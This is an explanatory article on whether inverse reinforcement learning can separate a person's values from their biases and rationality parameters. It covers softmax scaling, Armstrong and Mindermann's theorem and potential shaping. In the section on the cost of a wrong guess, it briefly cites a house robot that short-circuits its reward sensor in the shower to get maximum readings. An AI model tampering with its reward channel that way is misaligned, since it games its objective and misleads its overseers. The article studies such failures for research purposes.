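# Identifiability of Values Versus Biases When Inferring Goals From Behavior

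## Values, rationality parameters and identifiability

A person's behavior depends on what they want and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behavior. Someone who never goes to the gym may not care about fitness, or may care a great deal but keep putting off exercise. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable when different values of it would produce different data, so that the right data could in principle reveal it. The identifiability problem for values is to determine when behavior can reveal a person's goals separately from their errors, habits and biases. Economists have long studied this problem under the name revealed preference. In machine learning, it belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of goals from observed behavior, which dates from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

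### An apple over cake

Suppose someone gets the same choice every day between an apple and a slice of cake, and takes the apple 73% of the time. Researchers usually model a pattern like this with the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. With two options the rule reduces to

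P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of apple − value of cake)))

The scaling factor β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person chooses the more valuable option more often, and in the limit always chooses it.

If the apple is worth 1 unit more than the cake and β is 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the apple is worth only half a unit more and β is 2, the product of the two is still 1, so the result is still 73%. The same behavior could therefore come from someone who likes apples a good deal more than cake but chooses loosely, or from someone with a mild preference who follows it more closely. Helzner (2026) proves the general result in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, showing that multiplying every utility by a positive number and dividing the sensitivity parameter by the same number leaves every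 choice probability unchanged.

Helzner's remedy is to assign the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1 by convention, which fixes β at 1 for the apple eater. This is mostly harmless for a single person, since every explanation considered so far agrees that the person prefers the apple. But it can mislead when comparing people. A neighbor who takes the apple 88% of the time gets a β of 2 under the same convention, and so looks like the more consistent chooser, when the neighbor may instead like apples twice as much. The convention attributes the whole difference to consistency without any evidence from the choices.

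β itself is also ambiguous. AI researchers often call it a "rationality coefficient", but a low β can mean either carelessness or changeable tastes. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the low-value choices in a softmax model as occasional mistakes, or as exploration. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. They assume that the person always chooses what is best at that moment, but that part of its value is hidden from the observer, who may not know about a craving or a bruise on the apple. If the hidden part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel) with spread σ, the choices follow the softmax rule with β equal to 1/σ. On this reading, the person makes no mistake on the days they choose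 cake.

### Policies, planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define separate terms for an agent's behavior, values and rationality. A policy is a full description of what an agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in every situation. For the fruit eater, it is "apple 73%, cake 27%". A reward function represents values formally, as numbers for how much the agent values each situation and action. A planner maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the agent's rationality, errors and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π, and any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a decomposition of it. For example, "softmax with β = 1, apple ahead by 1" and "softmax with β = 2, apple ahead by 0.5" are both decompositions of the fruit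 eater's policy.

A planner's errors can be systematic rather than random. It can overweight whatever is close at hand, look only one step ahead, or act on false beliefs. Suppose someone eats cake whenever it is on the counter but never goes out to buy any. The reward function may rank cake highly, with the trip to the shop being a nuisance, or it may rank cake low, with the planner overweighting what is in view. These two decompositions imply different things about what would be good for the person, unlike the two softmax decompositions in the apple example.

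Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if the planner is unrestricted. Inferring a reward function from behavior therefore requires assuming a behavioral model, meaning a particular form of planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard models in IRL: perfect optimization, Boltzmann rationality, and a model related to Boltzmann rationality in which the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its behavior random. In sequential decisions, Boltzmann rationality applies the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that can follow from it, so an action with little immediate reward can still have a high value if it makes better actions available later.

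The rationality parameters of a behavioral model are the adjustable numbers, such as β, that describe how a person chooses and learns. Skalse and Abate argue that any model simple enough to use will be misspecified, meaning that it will not match the process that produced the behavior. Their reason is that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Some kinds of mismatch do more damage than others.

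### What more data can cure

Suppose the observer of the apple eater watches for longer. After 100 choices, of which 73 went to the apple, the 95% margin of error puts the true rate between about 64% and 82%, which implies a product of β and value difference between about 0.6 and 1.5. After 10,000 choices at the same rate, the range for the product shrinks to roughly 0.96 to 1.04. The extra choices make the estimate of the product much more precise but give no information about how it splits into β and the value difference.

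*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for biologists, distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine a single value for it. It is practically identifiable if the data one can actually collect are enough to estimate it with useful precision. The guide's example of a structural failure is the formula θ₁ × exp(θ₂x + θ₃), in which θ₁ and exp(θ₃) appear only as a product, so no set of measurements can separate them. The apple eater's β and value difference cannot be separated for the same reason.

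More data helps in one case and not in the other because of a difference in Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data respond to a small change in an unknown. Each new observation typically adds a similar amount of information, so the total grows in proportion to the number of observations and the uncertainty shrinks. But if β rises while the value difference falls so that their product stays at 1, the choice probabilities do not change. Each observation carries zero information about that kind of change, so collecting more observations cannot reveal it. The remedy is to change the model or the experiment, as Preston and colleagues advise for structural failures in general, but not every new experiment would solve the problem. Offering a pear as well would let the observer learn the ratio of the apple-cake gap to the apple-pear gap, but the unit for measuring either gap would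 still be missing.

Structural identifiability is necessary for recovering values from behavior, but it doesn't ensure that a realistic amount of data will yield precise estimates. Helzner studies a model in which an agent chooses among uncertain prospects and the analyst tries to infer both the agent's beliefs and the agent's utilities. From those choices alone the two are hard to tell apart, because a change in beliefs can nearly cancel the effect of a change in utilities. Helzner proves that the utilities become identifiable when the data also include choices among lotteries with known probabilities, which don't depend on the agent's beliefs. In simulations with realistic sample sizes and the total number of choices held equal, however, adding these lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

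Researchers have to judge how narrow a range must be to be useful. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted rigorous definition. Most researchers instead rely on simulation. They generate data from known parameter values and check whether the fitting procedure recovers them.

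### A model of learning from reward

The apple eater already knows what apples and cake are like. In many experiments people have to find out what the options are worth, and the model needs a second part. Wilson and Collins use a task with two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each payout is worth 1 point, and the player does not know the odds. The standard model keeps a running estimate V of each machine's value and revises it after every play of that machine:

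new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which the outcome beat or fell short of the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that the player adds to the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting estimate of 0, a win moves the estimate to 0.3. A second win moves it to 0.51, since the error is now only 0.7, and a loss then brings it down to about 0.36. The softmax rule converts the estimates into choice probabilities. If one machine's estimate is 0.51, the other's is still 0 and β is 3, the player picks the machine with the higher estimate about 82% of the time.

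The model has two free parameters, α and β, which describe how the player learns and chooses, and it takes the points as given. But over short runs of play, a low learning rate can look much like a weak interest in the points. Researchers also add other terms to the model, most commonly one for perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes.

### Economists, psychiatrists and designers of AI

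Economists encountered this problem first, and they still disagree about some of the oldest evidence. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not follow. If a person has one stable preference but responds noisily, and choosing and pricing are noisy in different ways, both methods should tend to favor the same option for that person, but not necessarily at the same rate. The rates are even less likely to match across a group with mixed tastes. The paper rechecks 747 experiments from two collections and finds that stable preferences could account for 80 to 90%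 of them.

They then used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and assumed that tastes and noise both follow normal distributions. Under those assumptions, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings. As they acknowledge, a rejection may count against stable preferences or against the assumptions about noise. Even with this better data, as in the apple eater's case, conclusions about what people want depend on assumptions about how they err.

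Psychiatrists approach the problem through the rationality parameters. They fit learning models like the one above to patients and healthy volunteers to find out, for instance, whether people with depression learn differently from reward. The value of this work depends on the parameters meaning the same thing across studies. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, a meta-analysis, calls this a core assumption of the field and lists it among its own limitations.

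Designers of AI systems want to learn people's values, not just predict their behavior. They build recommender systems to predict clicks in the hope of finding out what people like, but people can click mindlessly. *The Inversion Problem* treats this gap between behavior and values as typical of machine learning applied to human behavior. Not every application has to close it. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn which routes travelers prefer, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. Such a system can do well without determining whether drivers avoid a back road because they dislike it or because they have never heard of it. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that an inferred reward only has to be useful if the aim is to imitate behavior, but has to be true if the aim is to understand what someone wants.

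### Stipulated and inferred rewards

In a laboratory task, the experimenter usually sets the reward, in points or money, and estimates how people learn and choose. In value learning, the reward is unknown, and the designer has to get the rationality parameters from another source, often by just picking a number. Systems that learn from people's comparisons between pairs of answers commonly set the rationality parameter β to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the choices cannot identify β unless the person has also responded to some known reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that most current Bayesian methods still leave β to the designer.

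Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tried to supply the known reward by assigning a person a goal and asking for feedback as if that goal were the person's own. They use this feedback to estimate the rationality parameter β, then hold β fixed and infer the person's real goal from new feedback. In simulated grid worlds, four assigned goals with five responses each were enough to do about as well as knowing the true β, and much better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. With real people, the method also requires that they take up the assigned goal and pursue it about as carefully as their own.

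People may not adopt assigned rewards as given. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalyzed a task in which 800 people learned about options in fixed pairs. One option gave 10 points a quarter of the time but had always appeared beside a better one. Another gave one point three quarters of the time and had been the best in its pair. When later offered these two options together, people chose the first in only 42% of trials, even though it was worth more than three times as much on average. Measured in points, that is an error. Molinaro and Collins propose that people also reward themselves for picking the best option available, and in their fitted model this intrinsic reward carried slightly more weight than the points. The model fit best for only about a third of participants, though this was more than for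 any rival, so the exact form of the intrinsic reward remains open. A standard learning model that equated reward with points fit best for only 8%. An experimenter who assumes that participants want only points will mistake part of their goals for a flaw in their learning.

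## Why behavior alone cannot fix a person's values

Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it at home on clear ones. Most people would infer that she dislikes getting wet, finds the umbrella a nuisance, and knows that clouds often bring rain. Say that getting soaked is worth −1 to her, carrying the umbrella is worth −0.2, and it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 5% of clear ones. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth an average of −0.5 on a cloudy day and −0.05 on a clear one. Taking it is worth −0.2 on either, so she takes it only on cloudy days.

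Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether behavior like hers gives any reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its rivals. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the person's entire policy and exactly how the world responds to it. The observer can then predict everything the woman will do, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Asking her wouldn't help either, because the full policy includes what she would say, and saying "I hate getting wet" is another action that each explanation must account for.

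### Five explanations of one umbrella

A planner can choose actions badly or even ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use this freedom to build three alternative decompositions, which they call degenerate.

The indifferent planner outputs the same policy for every reward function. If that policy is the umbrella routine, the reward can be zero everywhere, which would mean the woman wants nothing. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It yields her behavior if the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, in which case she cares about the routine for its own sake and not about rain. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It also yields her behavior if the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, in which case she always does what she likes least.

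The sensible explanation also has a negative that fits the same behavior. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R). Under this explanation, the woman in the umbrella case would love to be soaked (+1), enjoys carrying an umbrella (+0.2), and reliably picks the worse option.

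| Explanation | How the planner picks | Cloudy day: value of carrying / leaving | Clear day: value of carrying / leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Highest expected value | −0.2 / −0.5 | −0.2 / −0.05 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Ignores the values | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward for the routine | Highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | Lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
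| Sensible, negated | Lowest expected value | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.05 |

All five rows produce the same behavior, but they call for very different kinds of help. In a storm, a friend acting on the top row would offer her shelter, while one acting on the bottom row would lock her out.

The general theorem states that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, since it only requires choosing a planner that outputs that policy no matter what reward it receives. So the woman might care only about winning at chess, with a planner that ignores chess and handles umbrellas exactly as she does. Her behavior also constrains the planner very little, since any planner that outputs her policy for at least one reward function remains a candidate. The result holds because Armstrong and Mindermann allow every conceivable planner. They see it as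 an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case can establish what ought to be.

This ambiguity is worse than the ones IRL researchers already knew about. Rescaling the rewards, as in the apple example, doesn't change the order of a person's preferences. Different reward functions can also share a best policy in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in other environments. With an unrestricted planner, new environments may not help, because the planner can be just as perverse or indifferent in those too.

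### The cost of a wrong guess

To assess how much could go wrong if an assistant acted on the wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann draw on work by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines with unreliable reward sensors. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any sensor fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether the shower really is good and the reading from baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behavior as the same sort of unreliable signal about what the person values.

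Damage is measured by regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the assistant's policy earned. Suppose an assistant packs the woman's bag on cloudy mornings, and each option could have any value to her between −1 and 1. In the worst case, the assistant picks an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1, so the regret is 2.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues pairs every possible reward function with its negative. If an assistant packs a person's umbrella 70% of the time, and having the umbrella is worth 1 and not having it is worth −1, the assistant earns 0.4 on average and its regret is 0.6. If those values are reversed, it earns −0.4 and its regret is 1.4. The two regrets add up to 2 however often the assistant packs the umbrella, so at least one of them is 1 or more. In general, every policy has at least half of the worst possible regret under some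 reward function. Tossing a coin keeps the regret at exactly half in this example, so the assistant gets the best guarantee by ignoring everything it has observed about the person.

Everitt and colleagues call this theorem "not surprising", because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the reading and the truth. The bound concerns the worst reward function, however far-fetched, and doesn't measure how likely a bad outcome is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, but the bound they borrow guarantees only half the maximum.

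### Adding a preference for simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler explanations are more likely, doesn't resolve the problem raised by results like these. It is the usual response because it seems to rule out explanations such as "She values only chess, but her planner happens to ignore chess", which looks needlessly complicated.

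They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A simplicity prior then gives each planner-reward pair an initial probability that halves with every extra bit. The argument depends on six basic operations, each of which a typical programming language can express briefly:

- attach a zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
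- run a planner on a reward function to get a policy
- put a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always outputs it
- turn a policy into the reward function that pays 1 for following it

Chaining these operations converts any explanation of the woman's behavior into a degenerate one. For example, running the sensible pair's planner on its reward function gives the umbrella routine, which can then be turned into an indifferent planner and paired with a zero reward. Similar chains produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and the minus-sign operation alone produces the negated pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these four conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits.

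In a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the behavior, because the conversions produce them from that pair and add at most c bits. Any pair is also within c bits of its own negative, because negating adds at most c bits and negating again restores the original.

Both proofs are sound, but they depend on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every rival needs an enormous program. The difference in complexity between any two languages is bounded, but the bound can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, the propositions are hard to dismiss on this ground alone, because a language rigged to favor the sensible pair already contains the answer.

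A more serious weakness is that pairs of "comparable" complexity can differ greatly in prior probability. A gap of c bits corresponds to a factor of 2^c in probability, so if c is 20, one pair can be about a million times more probable than another. The proposition about degenerate pairs is therefore consistent with the sensible pair being the simplest of all and far more probable than the others. To conclude that a simplicity prior misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be much more complex than the alternatives.

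The negated pair is harder to rule out. Two minus signs shouldn't take many bits. If they took five, the sensible pair would start out 32 times as probable as its negative. Both pairs predict the same behavior, so no observation would change those odds, and the observer would be left with a 3% chance that the woman's values are the reverse of what they seem. The sensible pair may not even be the simpler one. A programmer might naturally record soaking as a cost of 1 and carrying as a cost of 0.2, and write a planner that picks the lowest total. If those numbers are read as rewards, they and the planner form the negated pair.

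Philosophers also dispute whether simplicity should have this role. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor* (2022) argues that algorithmic simplicity can't justify Occam's razor and is better understood as a particular assumption about the world. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, though it also quotes a defense from statistical learning theory that doesn't need this belief. Defending simplicity as a means to better predictions would not help here, because every decomposition of a known policy makes the same predictions.

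### Reversing the sign

The same reversal appears in the softmax models that researchers fit to data. The apple eater's 73% also fits a β of −1 and an apple worth 1 unit less than the cake, since β times the difference in value is still 1. On that reading, the person prefers cake and tends to choose what they like less.

Researchers rarely encounter this solution because their models exclude it. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers both the rewards and the rationality of players in competitive games, notes the scale ambiguity only for positive multipliers. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature (the inverse of β) by the same negative number would also leave the predicted choices unchanged, but the model requires a positive temperature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) requires β to be positive, and *A Survey of Reinforcement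 Learning from Human Feedback* defines it from zero upward. If β is positive, choosing the apple 73% of the time implies preferring the apple. But the inferred direction of the preference depends on the restriction on β, which the choices can't test unless the researcher already knows something about what the person values.

In sequential decisions, reversing the planner takes more than a negative β. The standard model values each action by assuming that the best actions will follow, so the reversed planner must also assume that the worst actions will follow. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of −p already includes this assumption.

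Reversed values can explain a person's behavior even if she plans sensibly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, though he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, and calling is sensible under either one, given the corresponding belief about Bob's cards. Her other games or how she makes decisions might show which reward function she has, but only with further assumptions about how to interpret that evidence.

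Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what happens when a system has to learn the planner and the rewards together. They simulated agents moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning while also inferring the rewards. In one version, they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, so that it began with the assumption that agents try to do well. In another, they left this step out. They also tried replacing the network with an explicit planning algorithm. They then measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves on new grids, and how much reward a planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. For an agent that really was optimal, the results were:

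| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network first trained on optimal agents | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network without that training | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Explicit planning algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The network without the initial training predicted behavior best but learned almost nothing about the rewards. Its score of 2.6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the rewards it inferred were closer to being unrelated to the true ones than to being their opposite. The explicit algorithm predicted behavior poorly, partly because several moves were equally good in some grids, but it inferred the rewards well. Its assumptions happened to suit this agent, and it earned only 8.7% when the simulated agent chose noisily, by the softmax rule. These are small simulated worlds, but they show that a method can predict behavior better while giving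 a much worse account of what the agent wants.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible decompositions, meaning those that fit human judgments about rationality, are more complex than degenerate ones. They give three qualitative arguments for this but can't prove it, because they have no formal definition of "sensible".

Human bias is intricate. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of bias would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the umbrella example, suppose clouds in the woman's town bring rain only 10% of the time, but she believes the figure is 50%. The sensible explanation then implies that she makes a mistake worth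 0.1 on every cloudy day. The greedy explanation implies that she never makes a mistake, because the routine is what she wants. A sensible account of a whole life would have to imply the size of the person's mistake in every situation.

They also argue that judgments of rationality depend on who is judging. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that matches one person's judgments therefore seems to contain information about that person as well as about the behavior. Finally, they point out that thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one.

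None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behavior, so the pair may be no more complex than the shortest program that produces the same behavior. For the umbrella alone, listing the two cases is shorter than an explanation involving rain and discomfort. But once the policy also covers raincoats, puddles, leaking roofs and canceled picnics, a single dislike of getting wet could replace a long list of separate habits. If the same were true of a person's whole policy, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate it, and the degenerate pairs would be that program with a few extra lines.

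The argument might also prove too much, because a similar one can be made about physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and could construct a degenerate alternative in which the laws specify the entire history whatever the starting conditions. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist who only wants to predict events loses nothing by dividing the explanation between laws and starting conditions in a strange way, while someone trying to help another person needs to separate that person's wants from their errors correctly. It is also far from obvious that brains contain anything that corresponds neatly to a reward function. The shortest program for a person's behavior might describe neurons and habits, in which case the observer adds the division into planner and reward afterwards.

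The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and later authors differ in how strong a conclusion they draw from the paper. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that preferences cannot be inferred from behavior alone, which is right if "alone" means without any assumption about the planner. Skalse and Abate make the narrower claim that a learner that favors jointly simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available. Whether the learner would choose one depends on whether the conjecture is true.

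### Other measures of simplicity

Perhaps the penalty should include a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy pair is short but slow, because the planner checks every available action and runs the whole policy again for each check. With a thousand actions, it runs the policy a thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that combine length and running time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which can increase the penalty far more.

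Neither penalty affects the indifferent pair, whose planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a workaround in which the planner receives the program that computes the reward, finds the policy inside it, and runs the policy directly. They only sketch this proof, and it requires planners that can read programs. But the indifferent pair alone shows that a time penalty doesn't remove every degenerate solution. Whether the sensible pair might be simpler remains open.

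Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately doesn't work, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that these pairs can be mixed. For example, the planner could carry the umbrella on cloudy days whatever the reward, and on clear days act greedily on a reward for leaving the umbrella at home. Depending on how the situations are split, the complexity can be divided between planner and reward in any proportion. They don't show that such a mixture is simpler than the sensible pair, only that there is no reason to expect otherwise. Requiring similar complexity also doesn't rule out sign reversal, since negating both parts keeps their relative complexity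 roughly the same.

### How people read one another

People regularly infer each other's aims and often agree about them, which needs explaining if behavior can't reveal values. Armstrong had already raised this puzzle in a 2017 blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, using the example of a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted to press the second all along, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Even knowing the agent's complete program doesn't settle which reading is right, because all three fit it.

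Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. An observer who assumes that people usually dislike being soaked, and usually act to get what they want, will settle on the top row of the umbrella table without noticing the other four.

This answer is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to observers who assume nothing about planners. It also makes the theorem less discouraging in practice, because it suggests that workable assumptions exist and that ordinary people have them. People's agreement about each other's values is weaker evidence that these assumptions are correct, since people would agree just as much if they all inferred the opposite of each person's true values.

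Mathematical work on inferring values relies on assumptions too. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They allow for bad choices early on, but assume that either the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero or the learner's behavior approaches the softmax rule. Even then, they can guarantee successful inference in some settings and prove that no such guarantee is possible in others.

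### Rational structure in values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values are more predictable than this literature tends to suppose, because people want many things for the sake of other things. One can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, without ever having seen the cousin near a scorpion, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. An observer can therefore infer some values from other values, as well as from actions.

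In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 10, or 0.6, to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. Someone who sees her get the shot can infer that she dislikes the flu. A standard IRL system might instead assign reward to vaccination itself, and so learn nothing about her attitude to illness.

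If values have this structure, some degenerate explanations look much less attractive. A zero reward leaves nothing for instrumental values to serve, and a separate reward for each thing a person does ignores the connections between them. But the structure can't determine the sign of the values, because in de Font-Reaulx's formula, reversing every intrinsic value also reverses every instrumental value. Miriam would then value the flu at 10 and the vaccine at −0.6. These values fit together as well as the original ones, and a planner that picks the least valued option would still choose the shot.

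De Font-Reaulx mainly addresses a different problem, how to predict people's attitudes to things they have never had a chance to act on. To deal with the ambiguity of behavior itself, the paper relies on prior information about what people want and believe, and on the assumption that they act to get what they want. For instance, if a shopper known to hate anchovies picks up a can of them, the observer can infer a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assumption of this kind is necessary, so the paper doesn't refute their theorem. It does offer a way to learn more from behavior once that assumption is made. An observer who already knows that Miriam acts to get what she wants can learn from one flu shot how she is likely to feel about many other ways of staying well.

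## What choices reveal once a decision rule is assumed

If an observer knows exactly how a person turns values into choices, they only have to infer the values. They can rule out explanations in which the person ignores their goals or reliably picks the worst option. But the person's values can still be ambiguous, because people do some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and a choice often doesn't show which.

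### Two students who study equally often

On the evening before each weekly test, Tom either studies or watches television. He dislikes studying, which is worth −3 to him, but he wants to pass, which is worth 5. He passes if and only if he studies. Television and failing are both worth 0. He multiplies the next day's rewards by a discount factor γ of 0.8, so the long-run value of studying is −3 + 0.8 × 5 = 1, against 0 for television. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, he studies on 73% of these evenings. Priya faces the same choice, but she enjoys studying, which is worth 1 to her, and doesn't care whether she passes. Her long-run values are also 1 and 0, so she too studies on 73% of these evenings.

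Potential shaping is the operation that turns Tom's reward function into Priya's. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and changes the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in that state to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected potential of the next state)

Tom's rewards become Priya's if the potential is −5 for arriving at the test prepared and 0 for every other state. Passing is then worth 5 − 5 = 0, and studying is worth −3 − 0.8 × (−5) = 1.

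Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that potential shaping never changes a softmax agent's policy. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of an action and V(s) for the long-run value of being in a state. The two are linked by

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

For an agent that gets a bonus for randomness, with β = 1, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the available actions. Suppose that shaping adds Φ(s) to the Q of every action in state s. V(s) then also rises by Φ(s), because adding the same number to every Q adds that number to the logarithm. On the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, the shaped reward adds Φ(s) and subtracts γ times the expected potential of the next state, and the higher V of the next state cancels the subtraction. The right-hand side therefore equals the old Q plus Φ(s), as supposed. The equation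 has only one solution when γ is below 1, so these are the new long-run values. The softmax choice probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences in Q between actions in the same state, and Φ(s) is the same for all of those actions.

The argument also works for Boltzmann rationality, where V(s) is the value of the best available action, since that rises by Φ(s) too.

### How much stays hidden

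The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in such a model, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave the corresponding result for IRL. When the observer knows the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state), the discount factor and β, two reward functions give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

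With 10 states and 3 actions in each, an observer has 30 rewards to infer. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, leaving one number free per state. Cao and colleagues show that these free numbers are the long-run values of the states. The observer can pick any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behavior.

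Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect gives every state the same long-run value. Cao and colleagues describe this as a tacit assumption that the person is myopic. Applying these methods to Tom yields Priya's preferences, because if nothing he does affects his future, he must be studying for pleasure.

More demonstrations don't help with this, just as more choices didn't help separate the apple eater's β from the value difference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. But its measure of error excludes changes in the reward that don't affect behavior.

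The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to act for the person in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions that differ by potential shaping rank all policies in the same order, so an assistant that pursued Priya's rewards on Tom's behalf would serve him well as long as the tests continued unchanged. An observer who assumes perfect optimization learns less. If Tom always studied, the observer would learn that studying is better for him than television, but not by how much, and in larger problems couldn't generally rank the policies he rejected.

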